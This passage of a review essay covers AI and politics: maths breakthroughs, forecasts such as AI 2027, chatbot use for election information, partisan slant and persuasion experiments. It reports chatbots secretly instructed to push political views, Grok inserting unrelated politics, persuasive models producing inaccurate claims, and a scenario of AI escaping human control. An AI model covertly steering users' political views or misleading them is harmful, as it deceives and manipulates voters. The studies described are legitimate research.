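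Models also work in teams. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), an employee asked an unreleased Claude model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis in the summer of 2026. It failed, but Anthropic reports that it made progress on a related problem. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of certain points, the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, lie where the hypothesis places them, and Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2%. An unsigned summary, *Anthropic's Unreleased Claude Model Achieves Breakthrough on Riemann Hypothesis*, adds that the work took several days and used 60 subordinate agents.

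These results undercut two of the claims from 2025. Models do more than generate plausible text, and in mathematics they are no longer very far from human truth-finding, though they may have been in March 2025. Farrell and Shalizi still wrote in May 2026 that people can rig models up to produce text that "loosely" approximates human reasoning, which poorly describes a proof that has passed every check. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) mocks a dismissive 2021 nickname for language models in the title *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*.

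Claude, its tools and its user together revised the proof in the light of evidence, whether one credits the whole system or the model alone. A defender of the 2025 paper could answer that Lean did the truth-finding and Claude only supplied the text. But a checker can't write a proof, and unaided guessing would not get far. If each of the 17 million lines had an independent one-in-a-million chance of containing an error, the chance of an error-free proof would be about one in 24 million. A proof of this length is possible only if something finds and repairs mistakes along the way.

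The claim about scaling is harder to judge because nobody has tested scaling alone. Developers have added data and computing power, but they have also changed their training methods and given models new tools. Still, the claim has failed as a practical forecast that models would not soon become capable agents.

The remark about new goals is better supported, because people chose the problems in all these cases. Mathematics also has an unusually clear test of success, so skill at proofs does not guarantee good judgement about, say, a housing policy whose results will take ten years to appear.

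### Both an agent and a social technology

Models could still be a social technology even if they are agents, because agency depends on what something can do, and being part of a social technology depends on how it connects people. A village matchmaker, for example, is an intelligent agent and also part of how the village arranges marriages. If she became much cleverer, she would still connect families, and the village would have more reason to care how she did it.

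The Riemann proof fits both descriptions. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years. Claude combined the work of many mathematicians, as a social technology would, and also found steps that none of them had found.

Farrell and colleagues were therefore wrong to present the view of models as agents and the view of models as a kind of library as competing. Talk of superintelligent agents may, as they warned, distract people from who gains and who loses. But a theory that treats models only as a kind of library will also miss things, such as what happens when models start sending messages on their own.

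### Four views of political institutions

The dispute over agency underlies several broader forecasts. Farrell, in *Understanding AI as a social technology* (2025), contrasts the two most prominent, *AI 2027* (2025) and *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors, is a scenario in which companies use AI to speed up AI research until the systems exceed human intelligence. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and computers, which took a long time to change how people worked. A third paper, *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), by Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Seb Krier, examines what would happen to the state if AI matched or exceeded human decision-making in every field.

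| Authors | What they expect for political institutions | Revisions and other statements |
|---|---|---|
| Farrell and Shalizi | Bureaucracies and markets survive but become entangled with AI. Some problems ease, others get worse, and rival groups fight over the benefits. | In 2025 they argued that models are not agents. In 2026 they added that even a system with roughly human abilities would lose detail and leave political conflicts unresolved. |
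| Narayanan and Kapoor | Institutions adapt slowly, because organisations have to change how they work before they can use AI well. | A later guide explains that "normal" technologies can still have large and unpredictable effects on society. |
| Kokotajlo and co-authors | AI slips out of human control within a few years, helped by rivalry between the United States and China. At best, people barely keep it in check. | A note from November 2025 explains that 2027 was the authors' single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median forecasts were later. |
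| Bullock, Hammond and Krier | AI takes over much of the work of officials. Government becomes faster and more predictable, but also harder to understand and more dangerous to liberty. | In a separate 2025 piece, Hammond welcomed the prospect of software replacing much of the state. |

The mathematical results favour *AI 2027* on the speed of progress. Mowshowitz notes that just before the announcement, forecasters on the site Metaculus still expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 2035, and as recently as July they expected it in the 2040s. He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who argues that the methods should also work on anything with a definite test, including AI research. But the proof is no evidence that a model would pursue its own goals or escape human control, which the scenario also requires.

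Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that Claude was able to prove a theorem without any ministry having to reorganise itself first. Their argument concerns adoption, and they point out that air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology. They also think obstacles in the outside world will stop AI from improving itself all the way to superintelligence. This is their main disagreement with Kokotajlo and co-authors, since AI research might need much less outside cooperation than air traffic control does.

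Bullock and co-authors disagree with Farrell and Shalizi about officials' main task. If it is to carry out instructions, a sufficiently capable model can do it better. Farrell and Shalizi reply that officials constantly choose between goals that have no common measure. In the 1930s, for example, the US Work Projects Administration had to balance stimulating the economy against immediately helping the unemployed. A better model could have predicted how many jobs each plan would create, but no proof checker like Lean could have certified the right balance.

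Bullock and co-authors' forecast is most plausible if a ruler decides the balance and orders the software to apply it, but the ruler would still need reliable information from below. China's leaders have rewarded provincial officials for economic growth, and some officials responded by manipulating the statistics. Farrell and Shalizi expect that if the leaders used a model to assess each province instead, officials would have their staff write documents designed to get their province a good assessment.

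## How much political information now passes through AI?

More than a billion people use chatbots, but only a small share of their questions are about politics. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and Alphabet reported in October that Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users. Many people are counted in both figures. About half of American adults use chatbots, and Pew Research Center (2026) found that about a quarter use them every day.

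### News, elections and search summaries

Few people rely on chatbots for news, though the number is growing. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), which covers 48 markets, found that weekly use for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year. Only 1% of people named AI as their main source. The users tend to be people who already follow the news. Of those extremely interested in news, 19% use chatbots for it, compared with 7% of those not very interested.

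The American figures are similar. In August 2026, 15% of adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025, as Haner reports in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (2026). Another 65% never did.

Even fewer people use chatbots to find election information. Van Green (2026) reports in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* that 8% of American adults, or roughly 21 million people, were doing so for the midterms. Pew surveyed 5,273 adults from 12 to 18 October, so the figure excludes anyone who first asked in the final two weeks of the campaign.

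Other surveys produced higher numbers. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* describes a May poll in which 15% of 1,892 registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton, cites a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center in which 40% of adults reported using AI for election-related purposes. The surveys asked different questions, so someone who asked a chatbot in March to explain tariffs and remembered the answer when voting might count as a user in one survey and not in another.

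These figures may leave out people who read AI answers without opening a chatbot. Search engines now often put an AI summary above their links, and Eddy (2026) reports in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* that 77% of American adults see one at least sometimes. The share who see them often or extremely often rose from 45% to 59% in a year, although Eddy notes that people may just be noticing them more. A voter who searches for a candidate's name and reads the summary gets political information from a model, perhaps without realising it. More people probably get political information this way than through chatbots, but the surveys ask about searches of all kinds, and Google leaves summaries out of some searches about breaking news.

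### What people ask

Most people who use chatbots for an election want facts about the candidates. Of the users in Pew's October survey, 76% looked up candidates' positions and 71% checked something they had heard elsewhere, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a local news report on the survey. Forty percent wanted suggestions on how to decide whom to vote for. These percentages are based on only 427 users, so each could be off by nearly six points.

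The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes Robert Siebelink, a 54-year-old Californian who faced a ballot with 61 candidates for governor. He uploaded the ballot to Claude and asked which candidate best matched his values. People who had used AI this way said it let them vote with more confidence. By October, NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) was describing the same habit among early voters in the midterms.

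Such requests look much rarer in data from actual conversations. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations with Claude from a single week. About 5.75% of American conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and in 0.01% the user asked whom or what to vote for. The last figure is based on a few dozen conversations at most.

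Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* used a different Anthropic dataset, from April and May 2026, and put politics at about 0.5% of American conversations. Politics ranked 66th of 189 topics, level with home furnishing. This share is lower than the 5.75% in Anthropic's October analysis largely because that analysis counted every conversation that touched on politics in a broad sense, whereas the dataset gives each conversation a main topic. A student's request for help with an essay on immigration law would count towards the 5.75%, but its main topic in the dataset might be homework.

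Nearly half of the political conversations in that dataset ended in an explanation, and only 3% ended in advice or a recommendation. Free Systems also found that elections raise the political share of conversations, which rose by about 20% in eight states with May primaries relative to 22 states that voted later.

The increase in November was far larger. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics and more than 5% concerned elections or voting, ten times the share in the October analysis. Most people still wanted information, but in judicial races and ballot measures they were much more likely to ask Claude to help them weigh the options or decide. Voters usually hear little about these contests from other sources, so a model's answer may be most of the information they have.

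It is hard to say how much this has grown since the last presidential election. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) put election-related activity at just over 1% of use in the weeks before that vote, but the figure covered all of the company's products, including those that businesses build into their own software. Anthropic also defines the categories and does the counting in all its analyses, and outsiders cannot check the results against the conversations.

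### Why conversations are not people

A small share of conversations can involve a large share of users. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* covers 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that 65,689 American adults agreed to share over a year, an average of about 52 each. If 0.5% of those conversations, or 17,000, were about elections, they could have come from 17,000 people who had one each, about a quarter of the participants, or from 1,700 people who had ten each, less than 3%.

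Pew's finding that 8% of adults used chatbots for the election is consistent with Anthropic's finding that elections made up 0.51% of conversations, because the first figure counts people and the second counts conversations. In Pew's survey, 40% of the 8%, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to choose a candidate. Such requests could still be a smaller share of conversations, since someone who asked once in October might have had thirty other conversations that month about recipes and spreadsheets.

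That may not close the whole gap. Claude's users differ from ChatGPT's, and a request to compare two candidates could count as a search for suggestions in a survey but as a search for information in Anthropic's data. Estimating how many voters a model could influence requires the share of people who use it for political information, while the share of conversations measures how much of a chatbot's use is political.

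Politics is a small part of that work, but people increasingly ask chatbots for advice. According to OpenAI data reported in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026), practical advice now accounts for 28.1% of ChatGPT requests. It has overtaken writing, which fell from 34% in July 2024 to 21%. People who already ask a chatbot which boiler to buy can easily ask it about a ballot measure too.

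### Do the answers favour a side?

ChatGPT rarely tells people outright how to vote, but it adjusts its answers slightly to the person asking. The Algorithms+Elections Project recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states in the last four days before the midterms. Each asked the same election questions four times in their own account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two models, with no information about the memory setting, then rated every answer on a seven-point scale from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans).

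ChatGPT's answers vary even without memory, so the researchers first measured how far two answers without memory differed from each other. Answers with memory differed from these by 0.12 standard deviations more, or roughly 0.1 points on the scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. The difference seems to lie in what the answers emphasised, since their tone and sources were much the same. Of 576 answers to questions about voting advice, two contained an outright recommendation.

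These results are preliminary, and a tenth of a point is too little for a reader to notice. The slant would also partly cancel out in a national average, because it runs in opposite directions for Democrats and Republicans. The audit did not test whether an answer changes anyone's vote.

Chatbots also do not consistently share ChatGPT's reluctance to recommend candidates. NPR reported on 2 November 2026, the day before the election, that some chatbots got voting facts wrong and recommended candidates. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, found that the models they tried usually named a party when pressed.

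### A test of AI voting advice in Germany

Atkinson and Saproza then tested how good such advice would be. They wanted to know whether an ordinary model could do the job of the Wahl-O-Mat, a popular German website that asks people for their views and shows which parties agree with them. They gave Gemini 3 Flash the survey answers of 6,022 people who had voted in the 2025 federal election and asked which party each should have voted for.

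The model saw each voter's position on taxes and spending, immigration, and climate policy, on a scale from 1 to 11, and how important the voter considered each issue, from 1 to 5. It saw nothing about age, class or education. The researchers then scored the match between a voter and a party *j* as

$C_j=-\sum_i w_i\,|x_i-z_{ij}|$

where $x_i$ is the voter's position on issue *i*, $z_{ij}$ is the party's position according to a survey of experts, and $w_i$ is the importance of the issue to the voter. A perfect match scores zero, and every disagreement lowers the score.

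A voter might be at 9 on immigration (importance 5), 6 on taxes (importance 2) and 5 on climate (importance 3). A party at 7, 5 and 6 on the same issues scores −(10 + 2 + 3) = −15. A party at 10, 3 and 9 is closer on immigration but scores −(5 + 6 + 12) = −23. If the voter had chosen the second party and the model recommended the first, following the recommendation would improve the match by eight points. The average improvement in the study was 7.84.

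Gemini's choice was a better match than the actual vote for just over half of the voters. It was the same party for just over a third and a worse match for about 12%. The improvement was 43% larger for people with the least interest in politics than for people with the most. That is encouraging, because existing voting-advice websites mainly attract educated people who already follow politics.

But the comparison with actual votes makes the model look better than it is. People choose parties for many reasons besides these three issues, such as a party's record in government or a belief that it is dangerous, and the score treats those reasons as mistakes. Any adviser that looked only at the three issues would appear to improve on the voters. Atkinson and Saproza acknowledge that voters have other reasons and call this comparison an initial test.

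A stricter test compares Gemini's recommendation with the party that scores highest under the formula. The two matched for just under 70% of voters. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of voters, compared with 19% under the formula, and the left-wing Die Linke to under 2%, compared with 5%. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whom the formula matched with one of two other right-of-centre parties. If half a million people followed Gemini's advice, the AfD would get about 50,000 more votes than if they all followed the formula.

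Nobody knows the reason. The AfD may appear more often in the training text because journalists write about it so much, or Gemini may have placed the centre-right parties further from anti-immigration voters than the experts did. The researchers also tested only one model and gave it the voters in batches of about twenty, which is not how people normally use a chatbot. The Wahl-O-Mat's method has faults too, but it is public, so a party that feels unfairly treated can work out why it got a low score.

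### How often are answers about the news wrong?

Haner reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots told Pew they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes. This figure depends on what people notice, so it misses false answers they believed and may include accurate answers that people who distrust AI took to be wrong.

In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31%, and major inaccuracies affected 20%. Some answers still named Francis as pope weeks after his death.

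The 20% figure is the better guide to how often a reader would have been misled about an important fact, since an answer can be correct and still cite the wrong page. Both figures describe the free versions of chatbots from the spring of 2025, and the models have improved greatly since. But better reasoning alone will not fix errors like the one about the pope, because a model also needs an up-to-date page to read. The broadcasters also compete with chatbots for audiences, and they did not run the same checks on search results or newspaper articles for comparison.

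### Fewer visits to news sites and Wikipedia

Such pages depend on paid reporting or volunteers' time, and AI answers give readers less reason to visit them. *Google users are less likely to click on links* (Lieb, 2025) reports on the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to search pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to those without one. When a summary appeared, they clicked on a link inside it in 1% of visits.

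The summaries may not cause all of this difference, because Google decides which searches get one. Someone who types "how long is a senator's term" wants a single fact and might not have clicked on anything even without a summary, while someone who types the name of a newspaper is almost certain to click. A clean test would show summaries to randomly chosen users for the same searches.

The Reuters Institute asked people in 27 markets how often they click through to the original news source. Across the whole sample, 4% said they often or always do so from AI chatbots, compared with 19% from search and 17% from social media. The chatbot figure is low mostly because only 9% of the sample use chatbots for news. More than four in ten of those users say they often or always click through. This is hard to reconcile with the 1% in Lieb's tracking data, although chatbots and search summaries are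 different products, and people may exaggerate how careful they are.

Google search sent news sites 33% less traffic worldwide in November 2025 than in November 2024, according to Chartbeat, a company that measures publishers' traffic. For a site that gets a third of its visits from Google search, that would mean about 11% fewer visits in total.

AI is probably responsible for some of the fall, but there are other causes. People searched for news more than usual in November 2024 because of the American presidential election, so almost any later November would look low by comparison. Google regularly changes how it ranks pages, and younger people get more of their news from video on social media. Google also keeps AI summaries out of some breaking-news searches, so the summaries cannot easily explain lost visits to breaking stories.

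Wikipedia has lost readers too. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs it, reported in October 2025 that recent human page views were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. It noticed the fall only after improving its bot detection, prompted by an apparent surge of readers from Brazil that turned out to be bots. The foundation blamed both AI answers and social media for the fall. Wikipedia carries no advertising, so losing readers doesn't directly reduce its income, but its volunteer editors and most of its small donors come from its readers.

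### From lost readers to worse answers

Many publishers fear that AI answers will weaken the news sources those answers depend on, and that the answers will then get worse. Suppose a town's newspaper sends a reporter to a council meeting about closing a school. Residents used to read such stories on the paper's website, where they saw advertisements and sometimes subscribed. Now many ask a chatbot, which summarises the story. The paper earns less and stops covering the council. When the council considers closing a second school, the chatbot can find only the council's press release, and residents get a fluent answer that leaves out the parents' objections.

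The early links in this chain have the best evidence. Surveys show that more people are seeing AI answers, and Lieb's tracking data show fewer clicks where those answers appear, though the comparison was not randomised. Traffic to news sites has fallen, for several reasons. Lower traffic probably reduces advertising income, but the traffic figures do not show by how much. Newspapers did cut staff when advertising moved online in the 2000s. The last link, from thinner sources to poorer AI answers, has not been tested. Testing it would require comparing a model's answers about towns that lost their newspaper with its answers about similar towns that kept theirs.

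Several things could break the loop. Some AI companies pay publishers to use their articles, although a small-town paper has much less bargaining power than a national one. Models can also go through council minutes and recordings of meetings, which few residents have time to do. That would replace some routine reporting, but reporters would still be needed to telephone the parents or ask the council why the minutes are missing.

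News producers and distributors have conflicting interests even if chatbots' answers stay good. A newspaper pays to report a story, while the company that runs the chatbot keeps the reader. A newspaper that blocks the chatbot's software from its site may gain little, because the model can use another outlet's version. If every outlet blocked the software, the company would have to negotiate, but each outlet does better if it leaves the blocking to the others.

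If the loop takes hold, judicial races and ballot measures will probably suffer early. Few reporters cover them even now, and Anthropic found that voters were most inclined to ask a model what to do in these contests. When there is little independent reporting, a model has to rely more on what the candidates publish about themselves. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that campaign strategists have noticed this and are putting more material online in formats that chatbots are more likely to use, such as bullet points.

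## Can chatbots change what people believe and do?

Chatbots can shift people's political opinions in a single conversation, often by more than campaign advertisements do. Most of the evidence comes from survey experiments, in which researchers pay people to discuss a topic with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. The persuasion effect is the average difference in attitude or behaviour between people randomly assigned to have that conversation and people assigned not to. Outside these experiments, people may never have such a conversation, and an eight-week experiment under more ordinary conditions found a far smaller effect.

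### What makes a conversation persuasive

In the largest set of survey experiments, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), almost 77,000 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models for about nine minutes, and rated it again. Across 707 issues, the conversations moved people an average of 9.4 points on that scale towards the model's side. The average can rise by nine points without anyone changing sides, because a person who moves from 30 to 39 still disagrees with the statement.

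The researchers randomly varied the models' instructions. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people 8.3 points, while those told to supply facts and evidence moved them 10.6. Two techniques from earlier research on human persuasion did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, a non-judgemental exchange of personal stories.

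Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point, which suggests that personal data would do little to make chatbots more persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear gain from tailoring, or from interaction. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, however, found a conversation with GPT-4o 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. It is unclear why the two studies differ on interaction.

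Larger models were more persuasive, but training mattered more than size. Ten times the computing power added about 1.6 points, whereas two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had changed the later stages of training. The researchers also trained a separate model to pick the most persuasive of at least twelve draft replies. This raised a small model that anyone can download from about six points to nine, roughly level with one version of GPT-4o. A campaign or a foreign government could therefore get a persuasive chatbot without the cooperation of a large AI company.

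Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but instructing the newer version of GPT-4o to supply facts cut its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift people's views by 15.9 points. That combination made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30%, or six or seven, were inaccurate, compared with about one inaccurate claim in the average conversation.

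The inaccurate claims seem to be a by-product. When the researchers told a model to invent evidence, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, suggests in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a model eventually runs out of good facts when it has to produce a huge number of them.

### Presidential candidates

People usually have firmer views on presidential candidates than on most policies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025), Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change those views. Two months before the 2024 US election, 2,306 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*,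 2025).

*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That is about four times the effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. A pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Few people changed their planned vote. Lisa Argyle told Science News that the chatbots made people feel warmer towards the opposing candidate without changing their view of their own candidate.

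The effects were larger in experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections, where chatbots moved supporters of the other side by about ten points. Rand estimated that roughly one in ten respondents in those two countries switched their stated vote (The Star, *Studies*, 2025).

One likely reason for the difference is that Americans had already heard so much about Trump and Harris that a chatbot could add little. An experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs fits this explanation. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that its effect also reached double digits. Ballot measures were also among the contests in which voters were most inclined to ask Claude for help in 2026.

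Chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, despite instructions to stick to facts. Vargiu and Nai see a risk that persuasion by AI will exploit imbalances in the information models have learned. They report that about a third of the persuasive effect in the United States remained after a month.

### Chatbots against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In text conversations with members of the British public, they moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the models moved it 4.6 points more.

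The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but the debaters' improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The models normally replied in under a second with nearly 300 words. When the researchers slowed them to a minute and a half per message and limited them to about 50 words, the models only tied with the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. This suggests that the models' advantage lies mainly in how much material they can produce, and it may be smaller in speech, where everyone has to listen at the same speed.

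People were poor at spotting false claims. Whether they felt the other side had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims in the conversation that were inaccurate. More claims made a conversation more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true.

Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could be zero. A lasting shift of about two points from one conversation is still notable, but a campaign would probably need to repeat the conversation or hold it shortly before the vote.

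### From opinions to petitions

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could get people to act, rather than just move a slider on a survey, which takes little effort. In two studies with 14,779 British adults, models spent about seven minutes trying to persuade people to sign a real petition, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, the voting system or the treatment of pigs. To sign, people had to open another page, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind it.

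Compared with conversations on neutral subjects such as recycling, the conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. Donations to the organisations also rose, by an average of eight pence in the first study.

The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first study, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Across the eight strategies in the second study, it was 0.18. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures, although it still added 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would sign added 21.2, and letting the model combine strategies added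 23.7.

A probable explanation is that the two effects happen in different people. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among people who already had. Suppose Anna opposes a petition to change the voting system and Beth supports it. Facts might move Anna from 2 to 4 on a seven-point scale, a large change, but people who are lukewarm about a petition rarely sign it. Beth stays at 6, but the conversation gives her a reason to sign today. The invitation to sign can't explain the increase in signing on its own, because the control group could sign too.

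The split between supporters and others comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs a direct test. The near-zero correlations are also weaker evidence than they look, because they rest on only eight strategies, all with fairly similar effects on signing. With so few strategies, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant. The correlations also compare strategies rather than individuals, so they do not show that changing someone's opinion has no effect on what that person does.

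If the explanation is right, chatbots may be most useful to campaigns for mobilising people who already agree. Facebook's "I Voted" message worked in a similar way. However, these studies did not measure voting, which takes more effort than signing a petition.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In all these experiments, people had agreed to a conversation that the researchers set up. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes and it has a hidden instruction to promote a political view. Companies could give their chatbots such an instruction, and fear of this grew in 2025 when Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began inserting South African politics into unrelated conversations.

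The researchers built a chatbot with web search, voice and file upload that ran on two commercial models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. Participants used the chatbot for about four weeks to get to know it. In August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

- 1,422 people used a version that secretly argued against their own view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone.
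- 1,106 people used the ordinary version.
- 632 people used the ordinary version and then, in the final survey, had one open conversation with a chatbot that argued against their view of basic income.

When a conversation touched on something like jobs, taxes or automation, the hidden instruction allowed the chatbot to bring up basic income only once, with a sentence or two for or against it. Someone who asked how to budget after losing a job might get a useful answer, followed by a remark that a guaranteed monthly payment would make it easier to get by between jobs. The researchers chose basic income because it is relevant to many everyday questions and few Americans have firm views on it.

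Even so, the subject rarely came up. Participants received $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, but after five weeks only a third of the hidden-persuasion group had seen basic income mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to the chatbot's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page for all three groups. By the end, 60% of the hidden-persuasion group had seen a mention.

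Over the eight weeks, hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (0.05 points on a five-point scale), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations (0.49 points). The researchers also converted answers about a $1,500 monthly payment into votes on a hypothetical ballot measure. Hidden persuasion changed the vote by one percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation changed it by 21 points.

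Low exposure explains only part of this gap. The hidden instruction raised by 51 percentage points the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued for the assigned side. If those people account for the whole effect, they moved by an average of about 0.07 standard deviations (0.034/0.51), only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The hidden argument was also shorter, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. But more exposure didn't seem to increase the effect. People whose earlier habits offered the most openings for persuasion had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose habits offered the fewest, but they moved no further.

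The timing also favoured the open conversation. The researchers measured its effect immediately, while people in the hidden-persuasion group might have last read about basic income weeks earlier. Among those whose conversations had offered an opening for persuasion in the previous 24 hours, the hidden effect was 0.10 standard deviations, although this comparison was not planned. The hidden effect in the first survey was so small that the researchers cancelled a second, so it is unknown how much of the open conversation's effect lasted.

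A pilot experiment suggests that hidden persuasion works better when people are already discussing the subject. During the first month, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had secret instructions either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations relative to the balanced one, and the difference was still 0.10 standard deviations three weeks later. A voter who asks a chatbot about a ballot measure is in a similar position to these participants, because the conversation is already about the subject.

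Hidden persuasion can also harm the company that tries it. People in the hidden-persuasion group were more likely than the control group to feel that the chatbot was biased (by 0.12 standard deviations) and trying to persuade them (by 0.13). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it afterwards. These differences are small, and the group used the chatbot about as much as the others during the study. Participants knew from the consent form that they might see persuasive information, so they may have been more suspicious than ordinary users.

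Velez and colleagues explain why their experiment could overstate or understate the risk of hidden persuasion. It probably made such persuasion easier than it would be in real life, since it used a topic on which opinions are easy to move, paid people to chat and added features to create openings for persuasion. But a determined company could go further than the researchers did by training the model to persuade, making it argue more forcefully or having it draw on biased sources, and its users might have trusted the chatbot for years instead of weeks.

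### Multiplying reach by effect

A rough way to estimate the effect on an election is to multiply the share of people a chatbot reaches by the effect on each of them. About 8% of American adults used chatbots for information about the 2026 midterms. If each of them had an open conversation that moved support by 21 percentage points, the total shift would be

$0.08 \times 21 \approx 1.7$ percentage points.

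That would turn a 49–51 defeat into a win with 50.7% of the vote. But the calculation relies on several generous assumptions:

- **Everyone has the conversation.** Most people who used chatbots for the midterms wanted to look up facts, and they might not sit through an argument.
- **Every user has a vote to change.** In the experiment, the chatbot argued against each person's own view. In an election, it would have to push everyone towards the same side, which many users would already support.
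- **The effect lasts until people vote.** In the survey experiments, more than half of it had gone after a month.
- **The election is like the basic income question.** The 21-point figure counts neutral answers as votes against, so a single step on a five-point scale could change a vote. Few Americans changed their planned vote between Harris and Trump.
- **Nobody argues back.** A rival campaign could use chatbots too, and the two sides' efforts would partly cancel out.

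On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the friends and relatives whom a persuaded user might influence.

The table shows how the total changes with different assumptions. The second and third rows count only the 40% of election users who wanted suggestions on how to choose a candidate. The last row assumes that hidden persuasion reaches the quarter of American adults who use chatbots every day, since participants in the eight-week experiment were also frequent users.

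| Scenario | Adults reached | Change among them | Total shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| All election users have an open conversation | 8% | 21 points | 1.68 points |
| Only those who want suggestions have one | 3.2% | 21 points | 0.67 points |
| The same, with a third of the effect left on election day | 3.2% | 7 points | 0.22 points |
| All daily chatbot users receive hidden persuasion | 25% | 1 point | 0.25 points |

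Hidden persuasion can reach people who never ask about politics, which partly makes up for its weaker effect. But the last row assumes that every major chatbot promotes the same side, whereas a single company could reach only its own users. The estimate is also very uncertain, because the margin of error on the one-point effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. The total could therefore be from slightly below zero to about 0.9 points.

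About six million people voted in Florida in 2000, so a shift of 0.2 points would have been about 12,000 votes, far more than the 537 that decided the state. But almost anything, such as the weather, could have changed the result of a race that close, and a shift of this size would not change who wins most elections.

### How voters react to campaign chatbots

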